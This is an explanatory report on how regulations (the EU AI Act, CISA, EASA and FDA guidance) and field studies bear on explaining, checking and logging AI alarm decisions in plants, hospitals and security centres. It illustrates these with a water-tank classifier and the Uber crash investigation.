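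**Article 14 (human oversight).** The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The article lists interpretation tools as one factor to consider, but doesn't require a particular tool.

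Article 14 comes closest to requiring validation of a single decision, because a person needs some evidence about whether an alarm is right to decide sensibly whether to override it. But the law does not specify what that evidence must be. Judging by the earlier calculations, a sight glass and the training to use it would support this oversight at least as well as an attribution.

### Voluntary guidance for operational technology

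In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries issued voluntary guidance that advises operators to ask for explanations so they can validate AI outputs.

The agencies also give a reason to doubt that current explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants. The tools are meant to help AI developers understand how a model works, but an operator responding to an alarm has a different task. The explanations that the agencies recommend asking for may therefore not yet be adequate. Asking is still reasonable because it takes little effort and the agencies also want operators to check outputs against other sensors.

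They are more definite about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They worry that a model can invent a plausible but false answer. A plant that follows this advice could let a language model describe an alarm, but should not let it decide whether to shut down the plant.

CISA also recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs so that people can trace the AI system's decisions during an audit or forensic investigation. The system should have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of human users and other machines. If the plant's logs show only that "the control room" closed a valve, an investigator can't tell whether the operator or the software did it.

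Plants will find few technical standards that suit them. The agencies note that existing international AI standards mostly concern ordinary information technology. They also warn that regulators may require a robust audit trail of AI decisions, which can be difficult to produce.

### Explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers

The most detailed description of what an explanation should contain comes from aviation. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which lists objectives that companies can expect to meet when they seek approval. EASA does not present these objectives as definitive guidance.

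EASA separates two kinds of explainability. One helps engineers and investigators understand a model during development or after an event. The other, "operational explainability", gives pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers understandable information about how the system reached its result. The need for it depends on how much the AI system does:

| Level of AI | What the system does | Does the user need an explanation? |
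|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives, for example by highlighting nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond what existing systems provide |
| 1B | Helps a person decide, for example by suggesting a diversion route | Yes, to support the decision |
| 2A and 2B | Works with a person as part of a team | Yes, to cooperate with the system or negotiate with it |
| 3A | Acts independently, but a person can override it | Yes, enough to know when to override |
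| 3B | Acts with no human user | No |

The tank classifier would probably fall between levels 1A and 1B. Like a traffic display, it draws the operator's attention to something, but the operator also has to decide whether to shut down. If it counted as 1A, an ordinary well-designed alarm display would be enough.

From level 1B upwards, the developer should decide whether each relevant output needs an explanation. Any explanation should be clear, relevant, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. An explanation is relevant if the person can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea of an explanation that lets people verify an answer. EASA suggests possible contents, such as the goal of the action, the sources of the data and the weight of each factor, but an attribution covers only the weights.

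The amount of detail should depend on the situation and the person. An experienced pilot in an emergency needs a short explanation, while a novice with a low workload can use a longer one. A system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because this affects how the aircraft flies. In other time-critical situations, an explanation may be no use in the moment and can come afterwards. Training also matters, because pilots who already know how a system works can often explain its actions themselves.

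The concept paper's objective on validity states only that the developer should ensure each explanation is valid. The paper suggests how a developer could show that the objectives for the other qualities are met, but it offers no method for validity. This is a serious gap because the explanations that Fung and colleagues tested often pointed to the wrong device.

Other objectives cover checks as well as explanations. The system should monitor whether its inputs are within the operating range and how confident it is in its outputs. It should tell users when conditions are unsafe, and their training should include how to respond.

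EASA also describes what to record. The airline or other user needs data to monitor daily safety, the developer needs data to detect a gradual change in the inputs, and accident investigators need data to reconstruct what happened. For investigators, the record should include the order of inputs and outputs and any point where communication between the person and the AI system broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of what the person did at their workstation. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power.

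EASA is now turning these ideas into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal rules out safety-related systems that keep learning while in use, which makes it easier to reproduce a decision later. EASA plans a second proposal to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The agency told Halldale that explainability should help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely.

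The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA's framework sets. It told Halldale that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people can't understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third version of its concept paper, extending the framework to advanced automation in which the human user may be far away or absent during the operation. The agency accepted comments until 12 August.

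In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) described when checking a tool's outputs can reduce the evidence the tool needs. Aviation organisations normally have to show that a tool is good enough for its purpose, a process called qualification. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. It does need qualification if nobody verifies an output and people rely on it for safety-related work, and a higher risk calls for stronger evidence. These conditions apply to tools that approved organisations use, not to systems on board an aircraft, but the same reasoning supports adding an independent check, such as a gauge beside the tank.

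### The US test for medical software

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation helps to decide whether the government regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act, a law of 2016, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it revised in January 2026. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a device:

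1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

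For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The criterion does not call for an attribution or any other particular kind of explanation. Much of the recommended information describes the system as a whole. It could show a doctor, for example, that the developers had tested the software on few patients like theirs, but not necessarily why the software recommended one drug for this patient.

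The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The National Law Review explains that the 2026 version added language making both time pressure and the level of automation part of this criterion. One older passage still treats time pressure under the third criterion, possibly by oversight.

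The revision also relaxed the agency's policy on software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. In the agency's examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for this policy, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

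A medical counterpart of the tank alarm would be a program that analyses the signal from a heart monitor and calls a nurse. It would fail the first criterion because it analyses a signal, and probably the fourth because the nurse would have to act quickly. It would therefore be a device, however good its explanations were. Hospitals could still use it, but the FDA would oversee it.

Under the American test, a professional's review therefore partly replaces the regulator's. If a doctor has the time and information to check a recommendation, the agency can leave the software unregulated. The European aviation agency reasons similarly about tools, but it expects someone to verify the output itself, whereas the American test concerns review of the basis for the output. The difference could be large, because a gauge reading was far stronger evidence about the tank alarm than a plausible explanation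 was. A doctor reviewing a recommendation may do much better than the plant operator, because the doctor can also examine the patient.

### Contesting, supervising and investigating a decision

Some of these rules help a person contest a decision, some help an operator supervise it, and others help an investigator reconstruct it.

| Rule | Who receives what | When | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
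| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to an automated decision learns how their data led to the result | On request | Explain |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person learns the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, except in critical infrastructure | After the decision | Explain |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users receive output that they can interpret and override | Before and during use | Enable checking |
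| AI Act, Article 12 | Suppliers and users have logs | During use and for at least six months | Record |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Operators have documentation of the reasoning, other sensors and logs | During and after use | Explain, check and record |
| EASA concept paper (not binding) | Users receive a suitable explanation, and investigators receive data | Before, during or after the action | Explain, check and record |
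| FDA guidance (only for software that avoids device regulation) | Health professionals receive the basis of a recommendation | Before they decide | Enable checking |

A person contesting a decision usually has days or weeks to do so, and needs to know which facts counted against them. If a credit agency had recorded the wrong income, a counterfactual explanation showing what income would have changed the decision would help the customer find the error. The explanation must reflect how the agency made the decision, or the customer may correct a fact that made no difference.

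An operator supervising an alarm needs an explanation they can read in seconds and compare with the plant, such as the mismatch between the expected and reported change in level. This explanation would be useful even if the classifier had used a slightly different calculation, as long as the mismatch was real.

An investigator has the most time and the greatest need for detail. Suppose an operator dismissed an alarm and the tank overflowed. Engineers can rerun the classifier on the stored readings and use explanation methods too slow for the control room, but they also need to know what was on the operator's screen. An explanation computed a week later may be better than the one the operator saw, so it would be unfair to judge the operator by it. The plant should save the displayed explanation along with the readings.

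Logs have the same weakness as explanations if someone has tampered with the data. Investigators could reproduce the alarm exactly from a log of forged readings, but to find the true water level they would need a record from outside the controller, such as the operator's written gauge readings or data from the pump's electricity meter.

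## How explanation requirements work out in operation

These rules matter only where people use AI, and few industrial plants use it to detect attacks. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) investigated why by interviewing 18 people who protect such plants. The interviewees often struggled with the steps after detection, such as working out what an alarm means.

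### From alarm to diagnosis

*Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) outlines how plants handle alarms. Before an incident, engineers set up the detection system. During the incident, operators diagnose the alarms and respond. Afterwards, staff review the database of past alarms to improve the rules. A new AI detector helps engineers with the setup, but it can also give operators more alarms to diagnose.

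Diagnosis is harder than detection because the operator has to find out why a reading is unusual. In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) point out that a slight change in a sensor reading may come from an attack, a failing device or normal variation. The 52 industrial security professionals they surveyed reported poor security logs and gaps in communication between security and manufacturing teams. At the water plant, for example, the person looking at the alarm may not know that a technician cleaned the level sensor that morning.

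The practitioners that Fung and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for not using AI: their plants collect too little data, they don't trust suppliers' technology, and they have to satisfy regulators. Fung and colleagues recommend pilot projects in which practitioners can try a model and see how it works. This proposal is sensible but still needs testing.

Interviews in other industries show a similar gap between research and use. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) found that 80% of the industry papers it identified from the previous three years described successful AI detectors that the companies had developed themselves. Only two of the companies interviewed had done this, and four others had bought commercial products. Three participants received an email whenever a system detected a possible anomaly, but had come to ignore the emails because of false alarms.

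Good field evidence is also hard to collect. Asiri and colleagues first invited ten experts to interviews or focus groups, and all ten refused, mostly because they feared disclosing confidential information. Much of what we know about how people validate alarms therefore comes from computer security, where researchers have had better access.

### When a correct alarm needs no action

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of their centre's alarms were false positives. Further questions showed that for many of these alarms, the software had found exactly what its rule described, but the activity was legitimate. Analysts call such an alarm a benign trigger.

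One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. A local explanation could have shown the matching words. An analyst who knew what the customer sold would then have dismissed the alarm at once, but one who didn't might have found the explanation worrying.

Analysts needed this kind of background knowledge to interpret many alarms. In one centre, they investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Neither they nor the networking team sitting next to them had heard about the tool. Another analyst learned to check customers' working hours after a lack of traffic in Dubai on a Friday looked suspicious. An explanation of the detector could not have supplied these facts because the detector had no access to them.

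The analysts did want explanations, though. Some commercial tools showed a one-sentence description and hid the detection logic, so analysts had to inspect the raw network data. One said he couldn't have much respect for a product that didn't show why it raised an alarm. Analysts trusted alarms more when they had written the rules for their own organisation.

This is good evidence that unexplained alarms waste time and reduce trust. The interviews did not measure analysts' accuracy, so they don't show that explanations would improve it. Most of the centres were also in the security industry, and only two of the 20 people in an accompanying survey used tools based on machine learning.

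### Why analysts leave AI tools unused

In *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) studied a large financial company that had its own data scientists and several AI security tools. An informal poll suggested that few analysts used the tools. The researchers interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three managers to find out why.

Some analysts did not understand how the models reached their results and felt safer relying on their own analysis. But other problems had little to do with explanations. Earlier models had produced so many false alarms that the analysts lost confidence in the data scientists. One analyst heard about a model only after it was finished. Others feared that AI would take their jobs, and busy shifts left little time to work on new tools.

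The company held regular meetings to collect feedback, but these didn't reveal that analysts weren't using all the models. A data scientist suspected that the analysts were afraid to admit it. A manager who relied on those meetings could have believed that people were reviewing AI outputs when they were not.

Slavova and Zhauniarovich recommend simpler explanations, training, mentoring and better ways to give feedback. Their interviews can't show which of these would help most, and they acknowledge that the causal links they describe are logical rather than proven. Still, explanations alone would probably not have persuaded an analyst who expected mostly false alarms. Some analysts who did use the tools were grateful that the models spared them hours of scrolling through routine events.

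### A hospital that did without local explanations

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina took a different approach with Sepsis Watch, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues describe developing it in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). Every hour, a neural network uses each emergency patient's records to estimate the likelihood of sepsis developing within four hours, without giving reasons for its estimate.

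The developers made no deliberate effort to explain the model's scores. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so it was unclear what a good explanation would contain. Hospitals also follow a standard treatment whatever the cause, so knowing why the model gave a score would rarely change what doctors did.

In the hospital's Sepsis Watch system, a nurse monitors the model's output on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about each patient who is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis. The doctor decides whether to treat. The hospital added the nurse because an earlier warning system had overwhelmed staff. That system could produce over 100 pop-up messages a day for a single high-risk patient, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Only about one in five of Sepsis Watch's high-risk warnings is right, but the number of warnings is manageable. According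 to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, 14 patients met the criteria on an average day and 7 were at high risk.

The developers relied on several other things to earn trust and catch problems:

- They trained the model on the hospital's own patients, tested it on later ones and compared it with other methods.
- Clinicians reviewed patient records to help choose the warning threshold.
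- Four clinicians who had helped design the system used it during a three-month silent period before launch.
- A one-page "Model Facts" sheet told staff how accurate the model was, where not to use it and that it could not give reasons.
- An outside safety board oversaw the system, and a hospital committee discussed individual cases every month.

Before phoning the doctor, the nurses read the patient's chart so they could answer questions, a step nobody had planned. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output doesn't, and that people have to do considerable work to get from the output to the decision. The chart is not fully independent evidence, because the model uses much of the same data. Examining the patient gives the doctor a more independent check.

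For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses were generally positive about the model's accuracy. The doctors trusted it less, and some thought it gave too much weight to certain tests. Both groups said they didn't know enough to judge whether the model was valid.

Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can put an unexplained model into routine use with close supervision. Nobody compared the system with a version that explained its predictions, so explanations might still have helped. Sendak and colleagues built the system they describe, and their trial of its effect on patients was still under way when they wrote.

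### Too many alarms

A hospital can make a phone call for each of about 21 patients a day, but a large plant may have far more alarms. *Alarm Flood Reduction in Critical Infrastructures* (Schönböck, Retschitzegger and colleagues, 2025) describes a constant flood of alarms in energy and traffic systems, whose equipment is varied and spread over long distances.

Suppose the water company installs 50 detectors like the one on the tank. Each raises about 1.44 false alarms a day, for a total of about 72. At ten minutes each, that is 12 hours of work. The detectors also raise about seven correct alarms a day in total, which take another hour or so.

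If one operator is on duty at all times, alarms take up 55% of the working day. This sounds manageable, but alarms arrive at irregular intervals and sometimes have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes ten minutes, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

average wait = 10 minutes × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of time the operator is busy. With 50 detectors, the average wait is about six minutes. With 80 detectors, the operator is busy 88% of the time and the average wait rises to 35 minutes. Real waits would often be longer, because one fault can set off several alarms at once. An explanation that takes a minute to read lengthens the queue unless it saves at least a minute elsewhere.

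One remedy is to have someone screen the alarms, as Duke's nurses do. Nurses at another hospital passed on about 55% of sepsis alerts to doctors, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Security centres often combine several signals before raising an alarm. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 87 core studies of methods that filter, rank or group alerts, or that use generative AI to help analysts. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI has tried a language-model agent that summarises alerts for a university's security centre and suggests what to do with them. Early results suggest that it can reduce repetitive documentation.

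The water company could also use its physical check to sort the alarms. Suppose the check supports 90% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones. If operators immediately handle only the supported alarms, they have about ten a day instead of 79, and their daily work falls from 13 hours to about 100 minutes. But the check fails to support about five correct alarms a week, so the company should put unsupported alarms in a slower queue rather than delete them.

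A supplier's test results may not predict how much work a detector's alarms will create. Blakely found that detectors that did well on a simulator also tended to do well at a real facility, but their alarm rates on the simulator did not predict their alarm rates at the facility. A plant can use simulator results to help choose a detector, then run it silently for a few weeks to count the alarms.

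### Explanations that come too late

An alarm can wait in the queue until too little time is left to act on it. Suppose the tank's inlet valve is stuck open and the water is rising 6 centimetres a minute, with 60 centimetres to go, so the tank will overflow in ten minutes. If the alarm waits six minutes and the operator then spends ten minutes on it, the operator finishes six minutes after the overflow, even if the explanation appears instantly.

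At Duke, people rather than software sometimes caused the delay. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that a busy doctor could be out of reach for an hour or two. Some nurses also waited for more information to appear in a patient's record before they felt confident enough to call. Doctors said the calls were hard to time well, because they needed enough time to examine the patient, but a call was no use once they had made the diagnosis.

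One doctor noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, seemed to prompt a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If the order itself had raised the model's score, that score partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. A local explanation could have shown that the warning contained little new evidence.

The water company can sort its queue by how soon each problem could do damage, and write the response in advance. For example, the tank alarm could start with an instruction to read the sight glass and close the inlet valve if the level is too high, with the explanation provided later.

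### Model inputs instead of plant equipment

Even a timely explanation can be written for the wrong reader. Suppose an explanation gives 70% of the attribution to one of the classifier's inputs, the difference between the expected and measured change in level. An engineer who built the model knows that this input is calculated from the level sensor, both flow meters and the time between readings, but a technician who sees only its name does not know which device to inspect.

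Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* lists what an operator should learn from an alarm: what is wrong, what to do, how quickly to do it and what will happen if they don't. An attribution covers at most part of the first item. Engineers have to supply the rest from their knowledge of the plant.

Researchers at the University of Bristol have tried to produce explanations that identify the component behind an anomaly, according to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*. Such explanations are easier to use, but earlier tests showed that they may identify the wrong component. At the water plant, engineers could prepare a table listing the devices behind each model input, their locations and a way to check each one. For the input above, the display would list the level sensor and both flow meters, and suggest reading the sight glass first.

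The nurses at Duke do this translation themselves. When they phone a doctor, they describe the patient's symptoms, tests and treatment rather than the model's inputs.

### Missed events raise no alarm

People don't ask for an explanation when nothing seems to have happened. One of the Duke doctors knew of at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch, and did not know why the system had missed them. Several doctors asked for feedback on the system's success, including cases it had caught and they had missed.

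The tank classifier misses five false readings in a million windows, which is two or three a year. With 50 detectors, the company would miss about 130 a year. To find them, someone has to check windows that the classifier labelled "normal".

Random checks are a very inefficient way to do this. Only about one unflagged window in 200,000 contains a false reading, so staff who checked ten random windows a day would need about 55 years on average to find one. As calculated earlier, even 30,000 checks that found no false readings would only show that the rate is below about one in 10,000, which is roughly the rate for a classifier that never raised an alarm.

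The company can find more by choosing what to check:

- **Regular gauge readings.** An operator who reads the sight glass once a shift will find any false level reading that lasts all shift, whatever score the classifier gave it.
- **Disagreements.** A program can run the physical check on every window, and an engineer can look at those that fail the check but raised no alarm.
- **Near misses.** Windows with scores just below the threshold deserve more attention than average ones, though this method will not find an event that the classifier confidently called normal.
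- **Known faults.** When a technician replaces a broken sensor, an engineer can look up how the classifier scored its readings before the repair.

Once staff find a missed event, the usual methods can explain why the alarm didn't sound. An engineer can ask which readings would have had to be different for it to sound. If the answer is the same for several missed events, the engineer has found a weakness that explanations of alarms alone would not have revealed.

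### Suppliers who withhold details

A plant that buys its classifier may be unable to do any of this. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about some security tools whose detection logic was secret. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists dependence on opaque components among the conditions that infrastructure operators face and AI security research often ignores. Researchers tend to assume they can look inside the model and test it offline, while operators have to keep a plant running with a model the supplier controls.

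Some customers also withhold their network diagrams from outside security centres because they consider the diagrams too sensitive to share. An analyst may then have a good description of the alarm but not know what the affected computer does.

The water company needs to be able to submit changed readings and get back a score. This is enough for counterfactuals and many kinds of attribution, so the company does not need the supplier's source code. It does need the threshold, the test conditions, a version number and notice of every update. The company can get these terms most easily before it signs a contract. If the supplier refuses to let the company rerun old decisions, engineers will have to rely on the explanation the product displays and will be unable to test it.

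Information about AI models is not always shared within an organisation either. In Slavova and Zhauniarovich's study, some analysts knew almost nothing about the models, even though they worked in the same department as the data scientists.

### Explanations that nobody reads

A company can store an explanation for every alarm and pass an audit without helping its control room operators. Sendak and colleagues note that explanations in medicine may be available but play little part in routine care. They cite a hospital group that condensed 30 pages of guidelines into two simple actions and cut its rate of pressure sores by 80%. The staff did not need to see the full reasoning each time.

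The water company can measure whether operators use its explanations by logging when someone opens one on the display and for how long. If operators open only 5% of them, or close most within two seconds, the explanations are not helping to validate the alarms. Opening an explanation doesn't prove that someone understood it, so the company should also run occasional drills, for example by showing operators a false alarm whose explanation mentions a sensor that is out of service. If they accept the alarm as often as they would without the explanation, they are not using it.

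The remedy may be to show fewer explanations, for instance only on request or when a physical check contradicts the alarm. Engineers and investigators could still look up the rest.

### The investigation of the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. Its investigators could reconstruct the last seconds because the car had logged how its software classified her:

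| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Classified her as an unidentified object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched between "vehicle" and "unidentified object" |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified her as an unidentified object again |
| 1.2 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a planned one-second delay before responding |
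| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it failed to recognise that her steady walk across the road would bring her into the car's path.

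Investigators needed both the log and knowledge of the software's design to work this out. An attribution for the final "bicycle" label might have shown which sensor data produced it, but not that the label had kept changing or what the software discarded each time it changed. A recorder that saved only alerts would have been almost useless, because the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact and the important decisions were earlier ones that had seemed to need no response.

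The software log was only part of the explanation. A camera inside the car showed that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers.

### What to record about one decision

The same needs arise at the water plant, where a record of one decision should hold:

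| Item | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Time and place | The tank, the window's start and end, and the time on a clock shared by all the plant's systems |
| Readings | Every value that the classifier received, and the raw values before any processing |
| Recent history | Readings, scores and labels from the previous hour |
| Software | The versions of the classifier and its data processing, the threshold and any settings |
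| Output | The exact score and label, even if no alarm sounded |
| Other checks | Results of the range check and the physical check |
| Explanation | The text or chart on display, the method, the baseline and any random seed |
| Timing | When the alarm sounded, when the explanation appeared and when the operator opened it |
| Human action | What the operator did, the gauge reading and a short reason |
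| Plant conditions | Maintenance under way, replaced equipment and instruments out of service |
| Outcome | Whether the level reading was really false, who established this and how |

The automatic items should cover every window, including those the classifier labelled "normal". This takes little storage. If the plant stores 20 eight-byte numbers a minute for each detector, one detector produces about 84 megabytes a year and 50 detectors produce about 4 gigabytes. If engineers need an explanation that was not displayed, they can compute it later.

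Operators should have to fill in as little as possible. At 79 alarms a day, two minutes of typing for each would add over two and a half hours of work. Entering a gauge reading and choosing from a short list of reasons would take a few seconds, and operators could add a comment when something unusual happens.

The outcome is easy to leave blank because staff often learn it days later, when a technician opens the sensor or the maintenance department closes a repair. The company should assign someone to add it later. Without outcomes, the company can't calculate how often its alarms are right, find missed events or learn which explanations pointed to the real fault.
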